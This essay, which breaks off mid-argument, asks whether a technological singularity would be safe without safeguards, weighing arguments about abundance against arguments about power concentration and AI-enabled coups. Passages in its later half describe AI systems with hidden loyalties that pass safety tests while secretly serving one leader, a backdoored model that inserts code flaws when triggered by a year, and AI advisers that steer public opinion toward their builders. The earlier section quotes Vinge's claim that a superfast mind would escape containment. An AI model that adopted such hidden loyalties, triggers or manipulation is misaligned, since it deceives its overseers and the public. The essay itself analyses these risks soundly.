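# Would a technological singularity be safe for humanity without safeguards?

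## What a technological singularity is and what a safe one would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast and too far-reaching for people to predict or control with present models. The intelligence could be artificial (AI) or belong to people with enhanced minds, though most discussion concerns AI. Technologists disagree about whether a singularity will occur. Gordon Moore, whose law about the steady improvement of computer chips is often cited as evidence for a singularity, held that it would never occur. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was already happening. Whether a singularity would be safe for ordinary people is a separate question, and the answer depends first on what it would involve.

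### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, such as by going to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann borrowed the word in the 1950s or earlier for a moment when accelerating technology would change human life past recognition, though he seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Superhuman intelligence became part of the idea in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed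 to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers now usually call such a mind a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the singularity famous. He argued that Good had described the mechanism but not its worst implication, which is that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Vinge based his own case on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads first and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those trials at much higher speed would outpace humans by a similar margin, and old ways of predicting the world would stop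 working. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Five years later, on the Extropians email list (1998), a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and once it exists, further progress will be harder to understand than any in the past. He left the rest open, including whether the change would be a "hard takeoff" (too fast for people to respond to) or a "soft takeoff" (gradual). The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to get the list to examine Vinge's version closely, was exasperated. He thought the concept now meant only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge had left his dramatic opinions about dates and speed out of the definition without defending them. Hanson's objection was fair, and it matters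 for safety because the speed of the transition determines whether people have time to notice and correct a mistake, as they would over twenty years but not over a weekend.

It is also awkward to ask whether something unpredictable would be safe. But Hal Finney, another contributor to the list, pointed out that a crude model can be right about the few things it covers. Insects understand nothing about people, but a butterfly that flees from large animals responds to people well enough for its own needs. Similarly, people might fail to follow a superintelligence's reasoning and still be right about whether it needs their labour or whether anyone can overrule it.

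### Four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, comes to act as a superhuman mind.
- The link between a person and a computer grows so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

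The first three depend on better hardware. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, which now covers any method of raising human intelligence (computers, brain interfaces, drugs, genetics) rather than building a separate machine mind. He suspected it was the easier route, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human. It would also divide people into the unenhanced and the enhanced, whose abilities would far exceed the present human range. Vinge had hoped intelligence amplification would be a safer path, but he came to worry about a "rather sinister elite".

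By late 2026 the first route has gone much the furthest, and most of the evidence about a singularity is evidence about AI.

### How the runaway would work

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones, each round faster than the last. For AI it would run roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a system that does AI research as well as they do.
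2. They set many copies of it to work on improving AI.
3. The copies produce a better system, which is also a better researcher.
4. The better system takes over the research, and the next improvement arrives sooner.

Whether repeated improvement continues without limit or levels off depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If the first improvement counts as one unit and each one makes possible another *r* times as large, the total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on. If *r* is one half, the total never passes 2 and progress dies away. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. How fast this happens depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

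The series would end at some point, because chips take time to manufacture, experiments take time to run, and physics sets limits. Sceptics expect the loop to fade early, because researchers find the easy improvements first and past technologies have mostly followed an S-shaped curve of quick gains that level off. But the loop may still go a very long way before it levels off. Systems far beyond human ability would raise all the same safety questions even if progress slowed soon afterwards.

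AI already does much of the labour in AI research, but it is less clear how much faster this makes the research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on the model of that name, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Yet in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), from late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Kavukcuoglu's term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next system, whereas Good's machine did the designing itself. About 88% of the lab's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws a similar line between its model Claude,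 which was writing most of the company's code by May 2026, and a system that could design its own successor.

Figures from OpenAI hint at faster progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, some seven times faster. AI may not have caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then benefited all at once from ordinary human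 research that had built up in the meantime. Another pseudonymous writer there, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, looks at a broader index of model capabilities. On that index OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about twofold and at different times, which would fit a new training method that reached one company later than the other. An explosion would show up as repeated accelerations, and the record so far has too few for anyone to tell whether one is under way.

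### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge held that if a singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the danger and fears it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding it ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that containment would work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, work out how to escape. Builders could instead give the mind strict rules, but he thought that rules tight enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous version.

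Spending in 2026 supports his point about the pressure. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, describes the industry's trillion-dollar building programme as a bet on AI that makes better AI, and admits that today's revenue cannot justify it. Companies don't usually spend that much before the income arrives unless they fear a competitor will get there first.

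The record on whether a singularity is inevitable is more mixed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also proposed that labs adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and that each lab hold back at each limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss curve. He also warned that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and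 write code.

None of this slows progress toward a singularity, but it exposes a weak step in Vinge's argument. He shows that one competitor who stops alone will lose the race, then treats a joint agreement as equally hopeless. An agreement might also fail, but for different reasons, such as cheating or the difficulty of checking on rivals. The evidence therefore suggests that a singularity is hard for any one party to avoid, not that it is unavoidable.

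### Three conditions of safety

"Safe" can mean at least three things here, and a singularity could deliver some without the others.

1. **People survive.** No catastrophe kills humanity or a large part of it.
2. **People live at least as well as now.** This covers health and freedom as well as income, and it concerns ordinary people, those who neither control the technology nor have enhanced minds.
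3. **People keep a say over their future.** They can still influence the large decisions that shape their lives, and undo those that turn out badly.

Extinction would fail all three conditions. Vinge doubted that it was the most frightening prospect, and asked his readers to think of how humans treat animals. Livestock survive as species in enormous numbers, which meets the first condition but not the second or third. In his best case, he hoped that people who stayed unaltered would receive "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. They would be alive and comfortable but have no real say, and might never notice. Conversely, citizens could keep their votes and courts but lose their jobs to machines. Most of the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) could then shift to the capital share (the part paid to owners of assets). Many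 people would grow poorer under governments they had freely elected, though they would still have the means to change course.

Much writing on AI treats these three conditions as one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. On that view, humanity permanently loses control if alignment fails, and AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse count takeover by AI as one danger and takeover by the humans who control the AI as another. Alignment does not prevent the second, since an aligned system serves whoever commands it. They also expect a century's worth of technological progress within a few years, bringing many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Such decisions could lead to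 lock-in, an arrangement of power, wealth or values that can no longer be changed. Lock-in makes the third condition more important than it looks, because people with no say may live well for as long as their rulers wish it, but have no remedy if the rulers change their minds.

### Two kinds of safeguard, and the question

A safeguard is anything that makes a good outcome more likely. Motive-based safeguards rely on the powerful having good motives, such as a founder's sincere wish to share the gains or a machine's concern for people. Vinge relied on one when he hoped that humans would become their own successors and that memory of their roots would temper any injustice. Governance safeguards, such as elections, courts, treaties and legally enforceable shares in the wealth, work even if the powerful lack good motives, provided that somebody is strong enough to enforce them against the people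 they bind.

In an altruistic technocracy, those who control the technology rule, and they use it for everyone's good though nothing compels them to. Such a system relies entirely on the rulers' motives. It could meet the first two conditions well, but it meets the third only provisionally, because people have a say only as long as the rulers allow it.

The question is therefore how likely each of the three conditions is to hold if a singularity comes and neither kind of safeguard is in place. Someone who thinks a singularity is improbable can still answer it. Without safeguards, the powerful might still turn out to be kind, but nobody could count on it. All three conditions together can be no more likely to hold than the least likely one.

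Writers on the subject give five main answers:

- People would do well anyway, because abundance would make looking after everyone so cheap that even modest goodwill would be enough.
- A small group in control of the best AI would take power that nobody else could check, an outcome known as power concentration.
- People would lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as machines replaced them, with no seizure of power at all, which is called gradual disempowerment.
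- Enhanced people would leave the unenhanced so far behind that the latter could no longer compete or bargain with them.
- Superintelligent machines would pursue aims of their own in which human welfare counted for little or nothing.

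## The case that people would do well without special safeguards

The main argument for optimism is that if a singularity made the world enormously richer, keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would cost a tiny part of the total wealth. The powerful would need only a little generosity to pay for it without being forced.

The best-known recent version of this case comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a popular fear in Silicon Valley of a "permanent underclass". The essay *The permanent underclass* sets out the reasoning behind this fear. Today a talented person with little money can sometimes beat a rich competitor. Once machines do all the work, money will buy results directly, talent will stop mattering, and everyone will stay in the class they are in at that point. Some well-off people concluded that they had only a few years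 left to get rich.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, posted on Astral Codex Ten around New Year 2026, Scott Alexander told people to stop worrying about oligarchs taking over. He saw only a "tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" between human extinction and abundance for all, and he thought people would be fine even in those cases. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander joked that if Amodei came to own galaxies, the worst that could happen to the blog's readers would be owning a moon in one of them.

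### How cheap generosity could become

The moon example annoyed many readers, so in January Alexander restated the argument with figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew 100-fold, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, 1% of it would equal today's entire economy, so redistributing that 1% would keep everyone as well off as they are now. If it grew a million-fold, as it might if people settled the solar system, redistributing 0.0001% would be enough. For comparison, he estimates that the US now redistributes about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

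People who own shares might not need help. Alexander gives the example of someone with $25,000 in the stock market, who would have $2.5 million if the economy grew 100-fold and share prices kept pace. His advice was for well-off readers, however. The richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, so most people would depend far more on transfers than on investments.

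The argument does not depend on high wages either. Mechanize's *Life after work* predicts that full automation would lower wages, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, but still leave most people vastly better off, because they could live on investments, rents and government payments. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise allows that people could live well on dividends, welfare and charity.

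Alexander's 25% figure for America depends on safeguards, because governments collect that money by law and voters can punish a government that stops paying it out. Without those safeguards, only the 2% from charity remains. That is still twice what 100-fold growth would require and 20,000 times what million-fold growth would require, so the argument holds if donors keep giving at today's rate and the money goes to those who need it. Much of today's charity, however, pays for things like university buildings. Alexander expects donors to give enough, since many people getting rich from AI have expressed interest in charity after the singularity, but they may not follow through.

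### Why optimists expect the gains to spread

Other optimists think the benefits would reach people even without gifts. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and Google researcher who expects the singularity around 2045, appeals to history. He told Fortune (2017) that AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology are potentially existential risks, but that technology has so far helped people more than it has hurt them. Around 1900, farms and factories employed nearly two-thirds of American workers. They now employ about a tenth, and the rest moved into jobs that nobody in 1900 could have named. Altman expects the same again in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He writes that people can adapt to almost anything, and that a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake.

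The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman, that earlier machines were tools that let people do more, whereas a superintelligence would do both the old jobs and the new ones. The exceptions would be jobs that only count if a human does them. This is a good objection to using history to predict employment, but a weaker one to the broader claim that richer societies are better places to live.

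Kurzweil also relies on falling prices. Each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. He expects AI to make food, energy and housing cheaper in a similar way. When people suggest that the rich will keep the benefits for themselves, he points to mobile phones, which were expensive and worked badly when they were new. "Now they are very affordable and extremely useful," he says in an interview quoted in the PC Gamer article *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

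*An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (Honigmann, 2024), a review of Kurzweil's book, finds this argument naive about politics. Kurzweil writes that the fear of hoarding is "grounded in a misunderstanding", and Honigmann asks whether Kurzweil has ever met any of the wealthy elite. But phones spread because companies could make more money by selling to billions of people than to a few thousand. The profit motive is more dependable than charity, and Honigmann's question doesn't address it. It works only for customers who can pay, though. Someone with no wages and no assets gains nothing from cheap phones unless somebody gives them a phone or an income.

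Rivalry could also protect people. Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), suggests that several large AI companies might keep each other in check, or that many smaller groups might run freely available models. In either case, nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, just as nobody can today. Elections would continue, and voters who now oppose wealth taxes might change their minds when faced with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Alexander calls government intervention of this kind "pretty likely".

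This argument depends on elections, which are a safeguard, though it doesn't require anyone to be kind. Rivalry between states can also harm ordinary people. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), points out that human officials are slow, need sleep and have a fraction of AI's knowledge. A state in a dangerous conflict would therefore gain by handing more and more decisions to AI, and its enemies would have to do the same. Competition between states might prevent one ruler from controlling the world but still remove people from government everywhere.

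The last supporting argument is that people would become the superintelligence themselves. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil writes that AI "is not an alien invasion" but an extension of human minds, as a stick extends an arm. He predicts that in the late 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to artificial neurons in the cloud. By 2045 this would make human intelligence a million times greater. Altman is less specific but expects the "merge" to happen slowly, with some people choosing to "plug in" and many living much as before.

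Mowshowitz doubts that a merger of people and machines would last. He points to chess, where for a short time after computers began to beat people, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. Then the person stopped adding anything. Kurzweil could answer that the new neurons would be part of the person, unlike a computer advising a player. But if the biological part contributes almost nothing to a mind a million times larger, rivals will do as well or better without it. Machine intelligence is also far ahead of brain interfaces, so people may have to live with superintelligence before they can merge with it.

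Sam Altman's views are weak evidence that safeguards are unnecessary. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him saying in July 2026 that superintelligence would be "hugely positive". But in his 2025 essay, he said developers must solve alignment, and superintelligence must then become cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". His company, OpenAI, went further in April 2026, proposing higher taxes on capital gains, stronger safety nets and a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth (Fortune, 2026). In the same proposal, The Decoder noted, OpenAI warned that the gains might end up with a few firms "like OpenAI".

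### Whether property and transfers would survive

The arithmetic shows that looking after everyone would be affordable, but for people to live well, several other things must also go right, beginning with the survival of the institutions that give wealth its value. Shares and welfare entitlements are entries in databases, and they have value only while somebody with enough power honours them. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but it didn't protect them from Spaniards with better weapons. Critics of the idea that today's AI shares will one day buy galaxies argue that a superintelligence with its own aims would have no more reason than the Spaniards to respect a weaker party's property. They add that a superintelligence that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

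Shareholders might lose their property even if the machines were perfectly obedient. Borretti imagines a state at war that wants its companies' factories. Today governments have a reason not to seize businesses, because the people who run them work less hard if they expect to lose what they earn. An aligned AI would go straight back to work for its new owner, so the state would lose nothing by seizing the companies, and the shareholders would have no army to stop it.

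Alexander argues that property could survive the singularity, but concedes that this is only one of several scenarios. If the machines are misaligned, he says, rich and poor alike get nothing. If they are aligned, he expects them to behave like a good remote worker, who serves users well, obeys national law and answers to some board or government body. The people in charge at that point would mostly be rich and content with the existing order, and nobody would have time to design another, so money could survive too.

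Alexander's scenario is plausible, but it depends on two safeguards. Property survives because the law does, and because companies have built machines that obey the law. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if the present order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, nobody should expect their savings to count. Getting rich would therefore help only in the narrow range of outcomes between these two.

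### Whether the gift would last

People who live on gifts can also lose them. Workers today have some power over employers and governments because they can refuse to work if the terms are too bad. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that once machines do the work, politics and law alone would set everyone's income. Nothing would then prevent a government from halving the payments of people with the wrong opinions. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects existing institutions to cope quite well immediately after full automation, and then to decay irreversibly because the two sides no longer have any power over each other. If he is right, a good first decade would be very little evidence that the fifth would also be good.

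Optimists reply that there are many potential donors and that one might be enough. Commenters on the same blog pointed to the Giving Pledge, whose 236 billionaire signatories have promised to give away at least half their wealth, and to the status a donor would gain by supporting all of humanity. Mowshowitz, who is much more pessimistic than Altman about the singularity in general, also thinks a very rich society would choose to treat its poorest members rather well, though nothing would force it to.

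The number of donors matters more than this reply implies, because if one person can support everyone, everyone may come to depend on that person. Even a small risk of losing that support adds up over time. For example, if there is a 1% chance each year that the payments stop for good, the chance that they last a century is about 37% (0.99^100). Donors could reduce the risk by handing over land or shares, which are harder to take back than an allowance, but recipients would then be relying on property rights again.

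### Whether people could afford what is scarce

Alexander's 1% buys today's standard of living only if today's goods keep their prices, and some would not. He expects anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, to rise sharply in value, and even modest spending on such things changes the result greatly.

Suppose a fraction *f* of everyone's spending goes on things in fixed supply, such as land, and that the prices of those things rise as fast as the economy while all other prices stay the same. After the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the share of income needed to keep everyone as well off as now is *f* + (1 − *f*)/*G*. When *f* is zero, this gives Alexander's figures. When *f* is one tenth, it gives 10.9% after 100-fold growth and just over 10% after million-fold growth. Further growth hardly helps because the price of land rises with it. Ten per cent is well within what the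 American government redistributes today, but it is five times what charity redistributes. On these assumptions, modest goodwill would not be enough, and people would need something like a tax system.

History gives some support to this worry. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that within a hundred years growth would free rich and poor alike from the need to work. Basu (2024) says the forecast was badly wrong. Productivity has risen perhaps 100-fold since the days of peasant farming, yet some people in rich countries still work 60-hour weeks in jobs they hate to pay the rent. Optimists rightly answer that these people own amounts of clothing that only rich merchants could afford a thousand years ago, and phones that no emperor could have bought, but a person who is short of one necessity can be desperate however cheap everything else has become.

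There are ways to avoid scarcity. Alexander notes that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the Earth about 3,000 billionaires, so the rich could hardly use up all the room. He also suggests that many people might prefer virtual worlds, where space costs almost nothing. Kurzweil expects vertical farms and printed houses, which would reduce the land and labour that a comfortable life requires. These changes would all lower *f*, perhaps to almost zero. But settling other stars would take too long to help a family that can no longer afford to live in its city.

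### Whether people would get through the transition

Machines could take people's jobs before the economy has grown 100-fold. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries affected "may have a very bad time". He thinks their suffering would be temporary, but admits that they might be a very large group and that the bad period might outlast their savings. He advises having some money put aside, which is sensible advice for his readers but doesn't help people who have no money to save.

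Where people live would matter too. The 25% that the US government redistributes goes mostly to people in the US. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries without their own advanced AI could lose the ability to compete and have very little economic or political leverage over the countries that have it. They would also have no giant AI companies to tax. Some optimists expect the new wealth to spread through trade and foreign aid, as earlier inventions did. Trade would spread less wealth than before if these countries had little that others wanted to buy, so much would depend on aid.

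Alexander put a "vast ocean of total annihilation" next to his continent of abundance. His figures describe how people might live if they survive, but not how likely they are to survive.

### Comfort without a say

Alexander calls gradual disempowerment, coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people "serious concerns", but says they are about democracy, freedom, inequality and the meaning of life, not about his readers being poor. He urges people to fight against them. The Argument similarly tells workers who hope to escape the underclass by mastering AI tools early that whether an underclass emerges depends on politics, and that learning to use this year's software will make little difference.

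The No Set Gauge blog essay that prompted Alexander's 2025 post describes how people might live in comfort but without influence. Its best case is a richer, more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well and perhaps forever, but people without a lot of capital cannot affect the wider world, and those born poor stay poorer than their neighbours. Borretti compares such people to pets. Many readers might accept that life if the alternative were hardship, but it would still fail the third condition of safety, because the people living it could not change the arrangement if it turned bad.

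Economic growth makes material comfort easier to share, but not influence. An economy 100 times larger contains 100 times as many goods, so a rich person can give many away and scarcely notice. Control over what happens next does not multiply in the same way. A ruler who gives people real power to overrule him gives up as much control in a rich world as in a poor one, and he has more to lose if they use it.

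## The case that a small group would take control

No ruler has ever been able to rule alone. Rob Wiblin points out on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, that Vladimir Putin can't collect Russia's taxes himself or hold all the army's guns. Putin needs officials and soldiers, and he has to give some weight to what they want, because they could help someone else replace him. If AI did their work, a ruler could ignore them.

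Solving alignment would make this danger worse, because perfectly obedient machines would carry out any order they received.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, write that heads of state have always depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Company leaders depend on boards and executives in much the same way. Ordinary people have less leverage over the powerful, and it comes from their work, spending and military service.

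Anyone running a large project needs the cooperation of many workers. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the researcher Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders who depend on that many people have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, or some will quit, talk to journalists or do the job badly. This check on power comes from the need for workers rather than from any constitution, so it would disappear if large projects stopped needing them.

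Tom Davidson, who studies seizures of power at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge because countries gained an advantage from having educated, free populations. He expects AI to reverse this, since a country could then compete without its citizens. Industrialisation did not always bring democracy, as the Soviet Union showed under Stalin, but even Stalin needed engineers and factory workers, whereas a government with a sufficiently capable AI workforce would not need them.

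### How AI could make a coup easier

The fullest account of how someone might exploit this is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025). They argue that a very small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The AI they consider is better than the top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The most likely culprits are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

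In a post announcing the report, Davidson and colleagues summarize the threat in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. The familiar story of an AI takeover has the same steps, except that the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already argued that a few humans using AI to gain power over everyone else is a more likely threat than the war between AI and humanity shown in Hollywood films.

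The report's three risk factors are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Loyalty to a leader matters most in the armed forces. Human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but autonomous weapons would obey whomever their designers had chosen. Davidson and colleagues worry that a powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts his commands above the law. Armies would want to be careful, but fear of falling behind a rival could lead them to deploy such systems before they were safe. A leader might not need the army. Loyal AI throughout the civil service could monitor opponents, censor them and flood the country with propaganda until nobody could check him. Strikes would achieve little against a government that could give the strikers' jobs to machines. People asked to help him would have good reason to refuse,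 because he could replace them too once he was in power.

Hidden loyalties would work more like espionage. An AI system could pass its safety tests and do its job well while secretly serving one person. Such a loyalty could spread from just a few compromised systems, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. A chief executive who had replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could then make its successors loyal to him too, including the ones that governments and armies buy.

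Anthropic has shown that a crude version is possible by training a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Davidson, speaking to 80,000 Hours when GPT-5 was still in development, thought that models were not yet clever enough to keep up such a deception under thorough testing. Models have become far more capable since then, so his reassurance is out of date. He also argues that a planted loyalty is technically more plausible than a secret agenda that an AI develops by accident, because someone would be working hard to install and hide the loyalty. That seems right, though that person would leave traces. The 80,000 Hours profile notes that investigators might find evidence in the training data, provided that the company let them look and their own AI was good enough to help.

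With exclusive access, a few people could use the best AI before anyone else had anything comparable. Davidson estimates that the computers used to develop a superhuman system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. A company leader who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people planning a seizure of power full time. Companies already use some models internally before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that internal systems could give a company advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, which have traditionally belonged to states, without the democratic checks that states have. It also describes how a company could gain power without planning to, if a government came to rely on the company's AI for its most important operations.

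These dangers would be smaller if many organisations had equally good AI, but several things make that less likely. Training the best models costs so much that few can afford it, and serving an extra customer costs very little, which favours a monopoly. Some people also want governments to merge the leading AI projects into one, to protect the technology from spies or to stop companies from cutting corners on safety in a race. This might well reduce the risk of misaligned AI, but it would also put the strongest systems under one management.

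### Control without a coup

In a democracy, elected leaders may be more likely to seize control than soldiers. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, but few of them were in mature democracies. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) reviews research showing that democracies now more often erode because elected leaders gather power for themselves. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when voters elected Hugo Chávez. He and his successor then removed most of the limits on their power.

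In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an even quieter future, in which voters elect whichever candidate promises the nicest material benefits and are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

Her 80,000 Hours profile includes an invented scenario of how this might happen. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals, including some in China, are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

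By 2032 AI companies pay most of the federal government's taxes. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict a collapse and a Chinese victory if he goes ahead, and he drops the idea. Citizens who ask their AI systems about the merger hear persuasive arguments in its favour, because most of those systems come from the two companies. By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly but have no reason to, because their AI drafts most of the proposals and evaluates the options.

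The scenario combines an economic change with a change in what people know, and Hadshar thinks the two could take the place of a coup. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work better and pay more tax. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have more reason to please those companies. Progress might also be too fast for a four-year election cycle, and people might depend on AI advice that favoured whoever built it. Gradual disempowerment could involve similar changes, but in Hadshar's scenario somebody ends up in charge.

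Outsiders could test parts of this account by checking how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies, who can use the best models, and whether officials rely on one supplier for advice about that same supplier. These checks would help answer the objection that the account is impossible to disprove because a world where AI advisers have persuaded everyone that nothing is wrong looks the same as one where nothing is wrong. People in Hadshar's 2035 might also be safe and comfortable. They would lack only the third condition of safety, a say over their future, and many of them would never find out.

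Hadshar also considers a company or country that outgrows the rest of the world. About half of the world's income, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a monopoly on AI that did the same work could collect a large part of it. This looks like the hardest route, because the company or country would need to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some of the benefits of trade and keep its technology from spreading. No country now earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%.

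### An estimate of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the probabilities of various routes to a small group taking control. Overall, it gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up in control of humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment.

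Heads of government account for most of that 23%. In the likeliest two routes, either a dictator's country develops stronger AI than any democracy has, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Few people can still overrule an autocrat, so he needs only to win the AI race. An elected leader has legal command of an army, and a company could supply the AI. Routes through the leader of an AI company come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

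Either assumption might fail, so the 23% is not a forecast. If there is an even chance that both hold, the risk from these routes is about 12%. The cut-off also excludes rule by a few hundred people, which would be nearly as bad for everyone else.

The numbers are also largely guesswork. Some are nonplus's gut estimates, and the rest come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into smaller guesses is useful for finding out which steps matter, but it can't make the answer more accurate than what went into it. There is no record of past superintelligences to check it against, and the stated ranges are wide. I would therefore

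 trust the order of the routes more than the total, since the order follows from reasons that anyone can examine.

Company leaders' share of the risk is only 8% partly because a government would stop them. A government that can stop a company is itself a safeguard, so without safeguards the company's share would be higher.

### Whether anyone could stop them

Governments have courts, police and armies, and AI companies do not. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) accepts that governments have this advantage now but doubts that it would last through an intelligence explosion. Cotra argues that police and soldiers will increasingly need AI to protect the public from other AI. If one company's system became vastly better than the rest, the state would have to rely on that company for protection against its own product. The company could also keep the system to itself and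 use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

A reader replied to Cotra that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and that the executive branch would then have a lot of control over what the AI was trained to value. This convincingly answers the fear of a rogue company, but it isn't reassuring, because nationalisation would give the technology to the people who already account for most of nonplus's estimate.

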